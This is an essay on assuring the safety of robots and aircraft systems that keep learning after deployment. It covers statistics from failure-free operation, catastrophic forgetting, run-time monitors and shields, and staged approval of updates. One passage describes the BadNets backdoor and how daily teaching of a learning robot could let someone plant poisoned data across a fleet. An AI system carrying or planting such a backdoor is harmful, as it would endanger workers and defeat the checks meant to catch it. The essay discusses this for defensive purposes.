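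Even a fixed system needs a great deal of failure-free operation to demonstrate a very low failure rate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use the American average of about one death per 100 million miles driven as a benchmark. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average would still need 69 million miles without a death. Aviation rules imply a probability of catastrophic failure of at most one in a billion per flight hour, and by the same calculation, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), confidence in such low rates may require infeasible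 amounts of failure-free operation.

Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators approve aircraft without asking for statistical proof that the software is free of dangerous design faults. They accept evidence that the developer followed demanding practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical tests.

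### Approving the learning process instead

This practice suggests a reply to the first premise. If regulators accept a well-run development process in place of billions of flight hours, they could perhaps accept a well-run learning process too. The FAA leaves this option open, and also the option of building assurance into the operating environment.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because in aviation, people examine the finished product at the end of the process. A robot that learns every night and starts work in the morning skips that step. Evidence about its learning process would have to show that the process produces an acceptable policy from whatever data the workers and sensors supply. A mathematical guarantee could show this in principle, but the one from Mestres and colleagues would need tens of thousands of test runs for a single update of the loading robot.

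An assessor could also sample the versions that the process produces. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one version in 1,000 is unacceptable, the assessor would need to find about 3,000 versions in a row acceptable. Establishing each version's failure rate from operation alone would take three million hours, or nine billion hours for all 3,000. Monitoring each version in service would not be enough, because a version with ten times the permitted failure rate has a 79% chance of completing its one day of service, a total of 24,000 operating hours, without a failure.

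The sample would also have to include the kind of teaching the robot will get later. Three thousand versions taught by experienced staff are weak evidence about how the robot will behave after being taught by a new trainee in their first week.

Some recent work on automated vehicles treats the safety argument as a continuing activity. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), the argument should also cover the claim that the product will stay safe over future releases, with field indicators to monitor whether its claims still hold. This suits a product with distinct releases, because people can recheck the argument at each one. For a policy that changes continuously, someone has to decide when those checks happen.

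### Adaptation within fixed bounds

The second premise has a clear exception. The loading robot's braking estimate can change only within fixed limits, and an assessor can examine that whole range in advance. When the robot revises the estimate on an oily floor, its behaviour changes but stays within what the assessor approved.

The loss of the third X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, is a reason for caution about extending this reasoning to any controller that adjusts only a few numbers. The aircraft's adaptive controller, the MH-96, set its own gains, which determine how strongly the controls react to a given error. High gain gives precise control in thin air, but too much makes an aircraft oscillate. The MH-96 kept each gain as high as it could by raising it until a small oscillation began and then lowering it.

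On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the control system early in a flight by Michael Adams. Near the top of its climb, at about 81 km, the aircraft drifted off its heading, then entered a spin at around five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down in a steep dive. The pitch gain needed to fall as the air thickened, but the control system began a sustained oscillation that kept it from falling. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

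NASA's accident investigators attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument display and possible vertigo. The adaptive controller did not cause the spin, but it hindered the recovery. The aircraft had made 64 earlier flights with this controller, none of which included recovery from such a spin. Even if those flights counted as independent trials, they would support only the conclusion that the loss rate was below about 5% per flight.

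Setting a range for each number was not enough, because the danger came from the interaction between the adjusting rule, the gain and the aircraft. The loading robot's assessor would have to consider the same possibility. If the braking estimate swung between 1.5 and 3.5 m/s² every second, the robot's base could lurch back and forth even though each value was safe on its own.

NASA later flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned in flight, to find ways of keeping a damaged aircraft controllable. In early flights, a network estimated the aircraft's aerodynamics, but its output did not reach the controls. In later flights, a network's corrections did act on the controls while software imitated a jammed stabilator, a moving tail surface.

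In a 2007 NASA report, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes described mixed results. With the network adapting, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch when pilots flew in formation, but it also tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response amplify each other. The flights are good evidence that a network can learn while it helps to control an aircraft. They also show that adaptation can improve one part of the aircraft's behaviour while making another worse. An assessor who measured only pitch would have missed the problem in roll.

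### How much confidence carries over

The third premise, that nothing yet shows the new behaviour is safe, may be too strong. The March record must be some evidence of the June policy's safety if the two policies differ only a little. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, note that the usual statistical methods treat any change in the system or its use as invalidating the earlier evidence. Starting again after every change would be very expensive, so they calculate how much of the earlier evidence can carry over.

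The method is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with new evidence. Few assessors can justify a full distribution. In the conservative version, they state only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the result is the lowest confidence given by any distribution consistent with those beliefs.

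Let A be the March policy and B the June policy. The assessor has confidence φ that B is no worse than A, whatever A's true failure rate. They want to claim that B fails in at most a fraction p of loads, and they have some prior confidence that each policy meets a stricter limit ε. If A's failure-free record is extremely long and B has completed n loads without a failure, the lowest confidence in the claim is

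c = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Before B's first load, n = 0 and c = φ, the assessor's confidence that learning did no harm. The March record alone, however long, therefore cannot justify more confidence in the June policy than φ.

With φ = 0.9, p = 1 in 1,000 and ε = 1 in 10,000, confidence in the June policy starts at 90%. It reaches 95% after about 830 loads without a failure and 99% after about 2,660. Without any carry-over, the simple formula above requires about 3,000 loads for 95%. At 500 loads a day, the March record therefore cuts the wait for 95% from six days to less than two. A policy that changes every night still never reaches 95%, because it gets to only about 93% before the next change.

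Repeated changes are harder to assess than a single change. If each nightly change has an independent 90% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of ten does harm is 35%. To keep that chance at 90% over 250 working nights, each change would need a 99.96% chance of doing no harm. These figures are a rough guide, since a good change may repair a bad one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their results as a first step towards the general problem of many successive changes.

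The argument depends on where φ comes from. In their clearest case, engineers add an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed, and the remaining doubt is whether the engineers made a mistake. No comparable argument supports a system that has spent a night learning to load faster. They also point out that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety. Bishop and colleagues add that attempts to repair a machine learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate without a clear downward trend.

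The phrase "whatever A's true failure rate" is also essential. In an earlier version of the method, the assessor believed only that systems like B are usually no worse than systems like A. In one example, confidence in B then rose as A handled more demands without a failure, but started to fall after about 500 million. It fell because such a record suggests that A is exceptional, and the assessor's general belief about the two types still allows for B to be mediocre.

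Bishop and colleagues replace the claim about a failure rate with a more modest claim about the probability of no mishap over a limited future period. This suits machines such as a self-moving factory crane, which resembles the loading robot. If the assessor starts with 92% confidence that the design contains no dangerous fault, a period without mishaps supports 95% confidence that a further period five times as long will also have none. Two months without mishaps would therefore support that confidence for the next ten months. With 82% prior confidence, they would support it for only the next two.

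The calculation assumes that neither the machine nor its use changes. A policy that the robot learned last night has no past period of operation, so the guaranteed probability is just the prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues mention that sites like these traditionally avoid changing critical functions for this reason. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher in this field similarly says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence.

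Suppose a robot hits a shelf and retrains on the incident overnight. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative for the assessor to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start a new record. Starting a new record may look cautious, but if the assessor did so after every retraining, a robot that retrained each night could keep hitting shelves without its record ever showing more than one day's failures.

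The records must also include the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which only count failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Suppose the loading robot's person detector makes 50,000 decisions, misses two people and causes two needless stops. After an update, it misses four people and causes no needless stops in the same number of decisions. A log that only counts errors would show no change, because both versions made four.

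### How learning makes a policy worse

A realistic value for φ has to allow for the ways in which learning does harm. The best known is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes the parameters by −η∇L_new, where L_new is the loss on the new data, ∇L_new is its gradient and η is the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on the old data changes by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

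If the loss gradients for the old and new examples point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and training on the new examples raises the loss on the old ones. Unless the training includes old examples, no term in the update counteracts this increase.

Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias measured an extreme case of forgetting in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, introducing two new digits at a time. After the fifth pair, ordinary training left it with about 20% accuracy over all ten digits, the score of a network that knows only the last two. Training on all ten together gave about 98%. A robot that mixes old data into each update should forget far less, so the result shows how the mechanism works but doesn't predict how fast a factory robot would decline.

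Further learning is most likely to degrade behaviour in rare situations. If a robot moves 3,500 loads a week and someone steps out from behind a pallet once in 20,000 loads, there is an 84% chance that this won't happen in a given week. A robot that trains each week only on that week's data would usually get no practice at the emergency stop, and could get worse at it while its overall success rate kept rising.

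The FAA warns that systems can also become less safe than they originally were by learning information that is anomalous or inaccurate, or that does not generalise. XPENG's humanoid, for example, picked up its operators' hesitation. If a smudge on its scanner lens looked like an obstacle, the loading robot could similarly learn to drive through it, and later treat a person's leg the same way.

A subtler problem is that the robot's behaviour determines what data it collects. Suppose it starts crossing the walkway, and the regular staff learn to wait until it has passed. Its records soon contain hundreds of crossings with nobody in the way. A model trained on them will predict an empty walkway, and the policy may speed up. The records are accurate, but they describe staff who have learned to avoid the robot. A visitor who has not learned this is in more danger than in March. The failure-free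 hours from this period are misleading for the same reason.

People can also corrupt training data on purpose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a network that recognised American road signs. Some of its training data was altered so that it classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it. The network performed well on ordinary images, so a normal test would not have revealed the change. The attack targeted training before deployment, but a robot that learns in service accepts new training data every day from anyone who is allowed to teach it. If the fleet shares one policy, a malicious example at one site can affect all the others.

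### A frozen robot loses its evidence too

A defender of learning can object that the comparison so far favours the frozen robot by treating its approval as if it stayed valid. Distribution shift affects that robot too, so by June its operating conditions no longer match those of the March tests, even if its policy is identical. On this view, no deployed machine meets the standard applied to the learning robot, which can at least respond to the shift.

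The statistics support much of this reply. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged automated vehicle in one city as the season changes from winter to summer. In their numerical example, the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%, which they use to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the conservative confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%.

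The 1,000 winter scenarios count as only about 120 summer ones, even though the system has not changed and the conditions have become easier. The numbers are illustrative and the method is deliberately pessimistic, but an assessor going from summer to winter would have no good reason to assume even that conditions were no worse. Freezing a policy therefore preserves much less of its approval than the three premises suggest.

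The reply does not show that approval still holds after learning. A learning robot faces the same changes in its surroundings, and its policy changes as well. Engineers can also measure many changes in the surroundings without examining the policy, for example from weather records or with a gloss meter on the floor. Under the FAA's roadmap, the developer of a fixed aircraft system should consider the conditions expected over the product's whole life, and later departures from those conditions are left to the in-service monitoring that already exists for conventional systems. If near misses increase at the factory while the policy is fixed, investigators know to look at the surroundings, but with a learning robot they also have to work out which of last month's policies was running when each one happened.

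Asaadi and colleagues show what such monitoring can do when the network is fixed. On a small unmanned aircraft, a network with more than two million parameters uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and a conventional controller steers. A statistical model combines the images, the network's estimates and the output of a detector for unfamiliar images to calculate, at each moment, the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. The model can also forecast this probability a short time ahead, which could allow the aircraft to stop before the probability falls too low.

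The assurance figure can be high even when the model has no information about position. When the observations differ from the data behind the model, it spreads its probability evenly over the possible positions. It divides these into nine ranges, seven of which lie within two metres of the line. If each range gets an equal share, the assurance figure is 78%, and an operator who set the alarm to trigger below 75% would get no warning.

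The model also depends on tables, fitted to simulation runs, that link the network's estimates to the aircraft's later position. If the network kept learning, each update could change that link. Engineers would then have to refit and recheck the monitor as often as they recheck the policy.

Updating the robot can still be safer than freezing it. Suppose worn finger pads have raised the frozen robot's rate of dropped blanks from one to three in 10,000 loads. A successful update would restore the old rate, but a bad one would raise it to one in 100. If 1% of updates are bad, the expected rate after updating is about two in 10,000, so learning is the better option. If 5% are bad, it is about six in 10,000, twice the frozen robot's rate. The break-even point is about 2%, and the factory cannot tell from a learning method's success rate at loading whether its share of bad updates is above or below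 that.

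## Independent safety layers around a learning system

A factory can limit the harm from a bad update to its robot's policy even if it cannot tell how many updates are bad. Run-time assurance puts a small, fixed monitor between the unverified learning policy and the motors. The monitor checks each action the policy proposes. If the action would take the robot past a safety limit, the monitor substitutes an action from a fallback, such as full braking. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback before the robot enters service.

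Some military aircraft already have an independent safety layer. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats this as run-time assurance with a human as the unverified controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, so it would work the same way if a neural network were flying.

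This independence makes the approach attractive for a learning system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the monitor's verification when the main controller changes. If the monitor alone enforces a safety claim, the evidence for that claim remains valid after the controller learns, because the monitor has not changed since the assessor examined it. How much of an approval can rest on this evidence depends on how many claims a monitor can enforce and under what assumptions.

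### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture switches control of the machine between the policy and the fallback. The monitor needs a precise definition of when it is too late to avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time. The safe set contains only states from which the machine can still avoid the harm.

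Suppose the loading robot drives straight at a pallet and its fallback is full braking. At speed v, it covers v·t during its reaction time t and another v²/(2a) while braking at a. The safety margin is the distance d to the pallet minus both:

h = d − vt − v²/(2a)

The robot is in the safe set if h is at least zero. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 m. If the monitor runs 100 times a second, each cycle goes as follows:

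1. The policy proposes an action, such as driving on at 1.5 m/s.
2. The monitor calculates where that action would put the robot a hundredth of a second later.
3. If h would still be at least zero there, the action goes to the motors unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and the robot brakes.

At 0.60 m from the pallet, the next step would bring the robot to 0.585 m, with a margin of 0.06 m, so the monitor lets it drive on. At 0.53 m, the next step would make the margin negative, so the robot brakes. The robot starts in the safe set, and every accepted action keeps it there, as does the braking fallback. It therefore stays in the safe set however the policy chooses its actions, even if the policy learned something dangerous overnight.

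An arm with six joints has no such simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the next state. It accepts the action only if the simulated motion breaks no limit and ends somewhere the machine can safely remain, such as at a standstill. This works well in changing surroundings because a moved pallet only changes the simulation's inputs, but long predictions are more sensitive to noise. The fallback can also be unverified, such as a learned planner that generates escape routes, as long as the monitor checks each route. If the planner fails to find another route that passes, the robot follows the last one that did.

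Switching control between the policy and the fallback can make a machine jerk. If the policy regains control as soon as the margin is positive, it may accelerate straight back to the limit and trigger the brakes again. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the aisle staying clear for two seconds.

### Turning written rules into a shield

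Some safety rules are about order and timing, such as never starting a milling machine while the gripper is inside it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". Software then uses the rules and a rough model of the surroundings to compute a shield that determines which actions are allowed in each situation.

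In one example, a learner operates the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The software treats this as a game with 602 states, in which the learner chooses the valve setting and the flows can then take any values the model allows. It finds the states from which the learner can keep all the rules forever, whatever the flows, and the shield blocks every action that could lead out of those states.

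The valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once open it has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. A monitor that checked only the current level would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, since that level breaks no rule.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check each action after the learner chooses it and replace only the unsafe ones. The second method works even if the learner has no information about the shield.

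A rule against entering the walkway would stop the loading robot from taking the shortcut, no matter how high the shortcut's estimated value. The method needs a manageable number of distinct states, so it suits valve settings and floor zones better than the continuous movement of an arm.

### Slowing down before the limit

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a safety margin h, like the one above, with the condition that

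dh/dt ≥ −γh

The margin may shrink no faster than a set rate γ times its current value. With γ = 2 per second and 100 checks a second, it may lose at most 2% of its value between checks. Because each loss is at most 2% of what remains, a robot that starts with a positive margin keeps one.

At each check, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the condition. Let u be the robot's acceleration. At 1.5 m/s on the dry floor, the margin changes at a rate of −1.5 − 0.6u, so the condition becomes

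u ≤ (2h − 1.5)/0.6

| Distance to pallet | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.275 m | 0.75 m | 0 |
| 0.825 m | 0.30 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 0.525 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² |

The filter therefore starts to slow the robot at 1.275 m. If the policy already proposes braking at 2 m/s² when the pallet is 0.825 m away, the filter changes nothing. The last row shows that the filter never requires more than the brakes' maximum of 3 m/s² at this speed. If it did, no available action would satisfy the condition. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the key challenge of the method is finding a large safe set in which an acceptable action always exists.

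They also say that barrier filters avoid the jerking that switching causes but need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) partly contradicts this. It lists chattering, or rapid back-and-forth changes in control, as a problem with barrier filters, and recommends Simplex for machines with limited computing power. Both may be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory still runs in discrete steps on noisy measurements.

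### The same monitor on a wet floor

If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 0.15 + 0.5625 m, or about 0.71 m, to stop. A Simplex monitor that still uses a stopping distance of 0.525 m lets the robot continue at 0.60 m from the pallet, although a collision is already unavoidable. The fallback begins when the robot is about 0.53 m away, and the robot hits the pallet at roughly 0.85 m/s. The monitor's code is correct, but its safety proof assumes a dry floor.

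The barrier filter would do better here, largely by luck. On a long approach, it starts braking early enough that it never needs more than about 1.3 m/s², which the wet floor allows. But if a pallet slides into the robot's path 0.60 m ahead, the filter calls for 2.25 m/s² and the floor allows only 2 m/s². No filter could prevent that collision, so the robot would have to drive more slowly past places where obstacles can appear suddenly.

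If engineers designed the monitor for the earlier worst case of 1.5 m/s², the robot would need 0.90 m to brake and would often stop for obstacles it could have avoided. The monitor could instead use the robot's learned estimate of its braking, but engineers would then also have to verify the learning rule as part of the monitor.

The required distance also depends on people's movement. The robot takes 0.6 s to stop from 1.5 m/s on the dry floor, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time. This raises the required distance from 0.525 m to 1.425 m.

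Hobbs and colleagues discuss models that include a range of disturbances, so that the guarantee holds for every disturbance in the range. This is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the range. The tank's shield has a similar limit, because its guarantee covers only tanks that behave as the model assumes. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it when the tank holds 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the room.

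Sensor limitations can also invalidate the guarantee. The loading robot's scanner sits near the floor, so a monitor that relies on it may allow the arm to move towards someone leaning over a bench. Rushby argues in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that checking an action is much easier than choosing one, but that the monitor still needs a trustworthy assessment of the situation. If the monitor and the policy share a camera and it gets dirty, both can fail to detect the same person.

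### An aircraft that steers by camera

Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used software to search a flight simulator for conditions in which the system failed (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). In some, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and in others it left the runway. Retraining on these results eliminated several failure cases, but such a search cannot show that none remain.

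Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance layer around Boeing's system for a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design. Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline without using the network. One uses satellite navigation, one uses conventional image processing to find the painted line, and one uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate available.

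The inertial monitor is the last resort, which makes sense because its errors build up. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position off by half a metre after ten seconds and two metres after twenty.

The layer can order the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based on its current position and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which can avoid an unnecessary stop that would itself be a hazard on a runway. The design team used formal specifications to generate the selector and the component that issues these orders, with proofs of correctness.

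The layer was tested with deliberately badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another had learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

The behaviour in these tests resembles what a learning system might do after a bad update, and the same kind of layer handled both networks. But the tests are weak evidence about reliability because Cofer shows individual runs and gives no rates of missed or unnecessary interventions. The demonstration also used networks trained beforehand, so it did not test learning during operation. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. Taxiing is a favourable case because the main requirement is to stay within a certain distance of a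 line.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration of a harder task, avoiding other aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup each propose a plan. The assurance layer predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft would go, then selects a plan. The tests included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network.

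A separate mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found a defect. The network turned away as expected from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. An independent layer is useful in such cases if it detects the danger from the predicted paths, regardless of the network's output.

### Filters on robots that learn

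Researchers have also applied these filters to learned robot policies, with mixed results. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used a barrier filter during training and rewarded the policy for safer actions. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot running the trained policy then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without the filter. This suggests that a policy can learn to respect a safety limit. But without the filter, nothing enforces the limit, and a robot that keeps learning could stop respecting it after its next update.

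*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds safety constraints into a pretrained policy that generates movements by gradually refining random noise. On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the constrained policy avoided collisions 82.81% of the time and completed 81.62% of tasks, better than a barrier filter that corrected one action at a time. It still collided about 17% of the time, which is far from a guarantee of safety. Because the constraints are part of the process that generates the action, they are closer to a limit inside the learner than to an independent layer.

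Many safety filters for robot arms check only the gripper, which would not stop the loading robot's elbow from hitting someone. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses several arm segments and moving hazards.

Companies are starting to sell components for such layers. NVIDIA says its Halos for Robotics platform includes a "safety island", a processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the computer that runs the AI. The company describes it as capable of SIL 3, the second highest of four safety levels in the industrial standard IEC 61508. The platform also uses cameras mounted around the worksite, which could help a robot detect someone behind a pallet. NVIDIA says Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people.

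These are the company's own claims. A separate processor protects the monitor if the main computer crashes, but the processor's rating doesn't show that the monitor will recognise a person or use the correct braking distance.

### What a learner picks up from the monitor

A monitor changes the data a robot learns from. For example, the policy may propose driving on towards a pallet, and the monitor may brake instead. The robot then waits, drives round the pallet and seats the blank. If the situation after braking has a value of 0.80, the value update assigns a target of about 0.79 to the action recorded for that step, and the designer has to decide whether to record the driving that the policy proposed or the braking that the monitor carried out.

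- If the record contains the proposed action, the robot learns that driving on is worth 0.79, although it never drove on.
- If the record contains the executed action, braking gets the credit it deserves. Driving on keeps its untested estimate, as it does after a human takeover.
- If the record contains both, the designer can give braking its actual result and driving on a penalty, so the robot has a reason to stop proposing it.

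Alshiekh and colleagues consider both rewarding and penalising an unsafe action that the learner proposes. If the action is rewarded, it may become part of the best policy, which is harmless only as long as the shield corrects it. A penalty teaches the learner to avoid the action, but does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. They conclude that the shield must stay active after training in either case.

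In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents come to depend on a safety monitor used during training. They trained 880 agents with different monitors, penalties and ways of recording the corrected action, then evaluated them with the monitor on and off. They concluded that training with a monitor always carries a risk of dependence. When they also repeated published comparisons under fairer conditions, almost all of the claimed advantages of safe reinforcement learning methods disappeared.

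*Learning When to Act* (2026) presents reliance on the monitor partly as a benefit. Its policies control a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a four-rotor drone, and also choose how long to wait between control updates. When the monitor and its penalty were removed, the average wait fell on all three tasks, for example from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on the cart, so the monitor had allowed the policy to act less often. In another variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps, so the fallback controlled the pendulum most of the time.

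Such reliance weakens the safety argument even if the monitor never fails in testing. In a theory Rushby describes, the failure probability of the whole system depends on how often the main controller fails and how likely the monitor is to contain a fault. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous proposal in one of 1,000 loads, and the assessor is 99.9% confident that the monitor is free of faults. If a faulty monitor would miss every such proposal, the chance of harm per load is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the policy learns to rely on the monitor and makes a dangerous proposal in one of ten loads, the chance rises to one in 10,000.

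The factory should therefore record how often the monitor steps in and investigate any increase, even if nobody gets hurt. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### Fallbacks that cause harm

The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that can take control of an aircraft can also crash it. For instance, it must not activate during aerial refuelling or when a sensor it depends on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

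False alarms can lead people to switch a safety system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to do so. The system's developers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on these tests, they decided that the system should wait until 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

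The loading robot would need a very low false alarm rate too. If its monitor ran 100 checks a second and one check in 10,000 raised a false alarm, the robot would stop every 100 seconds on average, and workers would soon look for a way to disable the monitor.

Stopping is usually a good fallback for a robot on wheels, but it is not always safe. Braking at 3 m/s² while carrying a 10 kg blank puts 30 N on the grip, which may make the blank slip. If the arm has pressed someone against the milling machine, freezing it can keep them trapped. Backing away might free them but hit a colleague behind the robot.

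Hobbs and colleagues describe the same kind of conflict in aircraft. A system that handles the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. A single integrated monitor can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is no longer small and takes much more time and money to develop.

### Hazards that are not a distance or a speed

The main objection to safety layers is that many hazards do not appear in the quantities they monitor. Suppose the robot seats a blank with a metal chip under one edge. The arm is in the right place, stationary and within its force limits, but when the milling machine starts, it throws the blank across the hall. Or suppose the arm rises quickly a metre behind a worker, and she jumps back into the path of a forklift. A monitor that checks distance, speed and force would allow both actions.

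Some researchers respond by giving monitors richer rules. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts AEGIS, a fast barrier filter that uses geometry to prevent collisions, with RoboGuard, which uses a large language model to translate safety rules from ordinary language into temporal logic. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work that uses barrier functions to enforce semantic constraints, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. For the loading robot, such a constraint might be to keep dripping blanks away from electrical cabinets.

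Such rules cover more hazards, but they make safety depend partly on a learned model again. A verified filter can keep the arm outside a marked region, but a learned model may be needed to recognise the cabinet and set the region's boundaries. A rule about startled workers would need a model that predicts what startles people. If either model is wrong, or becomes wrong as it keeps learning, the filter will enforce the wrong limit even when the filter itself works correctly.

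Rushby proposes starting with existing rules, such as traffic codes and flight manuals, and turning them into logic. He believes monitors based on these rules would surely have prevented several fatal crashes of partly automated cars, including one in March 2018 in which an Uber test car hit a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. That seems too confident because, by his own account, the car did not see her, and a monitor would have needed to see her to prevent the crash. He also warns that the history of expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, gives reason for caution.

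A factory can often address the hazard more simply by adding a sensor for it. Three contact switches under the blank, wired so that the milling machine starts only if all three close, would catch many badly seated parts. A small monitor can then check whether the part is in place, so the policy doesn't have to. A factory can add such sensors only for hazards that someone has thought of.

It can also lower the speed limit for everything the robot does near people. At 0.3 m/s on the dry floor, the robot stops within 4.5 cm and is probably less likely to startle anyone. This requires no list of hazards, but the 20-second detour round the walkway now takes 100 seconds. The lower limit also doesn't help with the chip under the blank, because a slow arm can seat a part as badly as a fast one. If no sensor detects a hazard like that, safety still depends on what the policy has learned.

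## Checking and approving each learned change

If no sensor can detect a metal chip under the blank, the factory has to find out whether a newly learned policy tends to leave chips there before letting it load a machine. The factory can continue training whenever new data arrive, but let each updated policy control the arm only after it has passed a set of checks.

### A gate between learning and acting

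Suppose a company owns 40 loading robots that share one policy. A gate for them could work like this:

1. The active policy keeps working while a copy of it, the candidate, trains on the latest corrections and outcomes.
2. The candidate takes a fixed set of tests covering every earlier skill and every known hazard, mostly in simulation.
3. The candidate runs silently on the working robots. It receives their live sensor readings, but its proposed actions go to a log instead of the motors.
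4. Two robots switch to the candidate, at reduced speed and with someone watching.
5. If these two do well, the other 38 follow. Each robot keeps the old policy in storage so that it can switch back.

The fixed tests guard against catastrophic forgetting. A robot that did not practice emergency stops this week must still pass the test in which someone steps out from behind a pallet.

Silent running would reveal the walkway shortcut on the first day, because the log would show the candidate turning towards the painted line. It would not show what would happen after that turn, because the active policy keeps steering round the walkway and silent running tests the candidate only in situations that the active policy reaches. Cloning has the same weakness when all the data come from the teacher's path.

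Switching back restores the old parameters but little else. If bad corrections caused the fault, they are still in the training data, and the next candidate will probably learn the same fault unless someone removes them.

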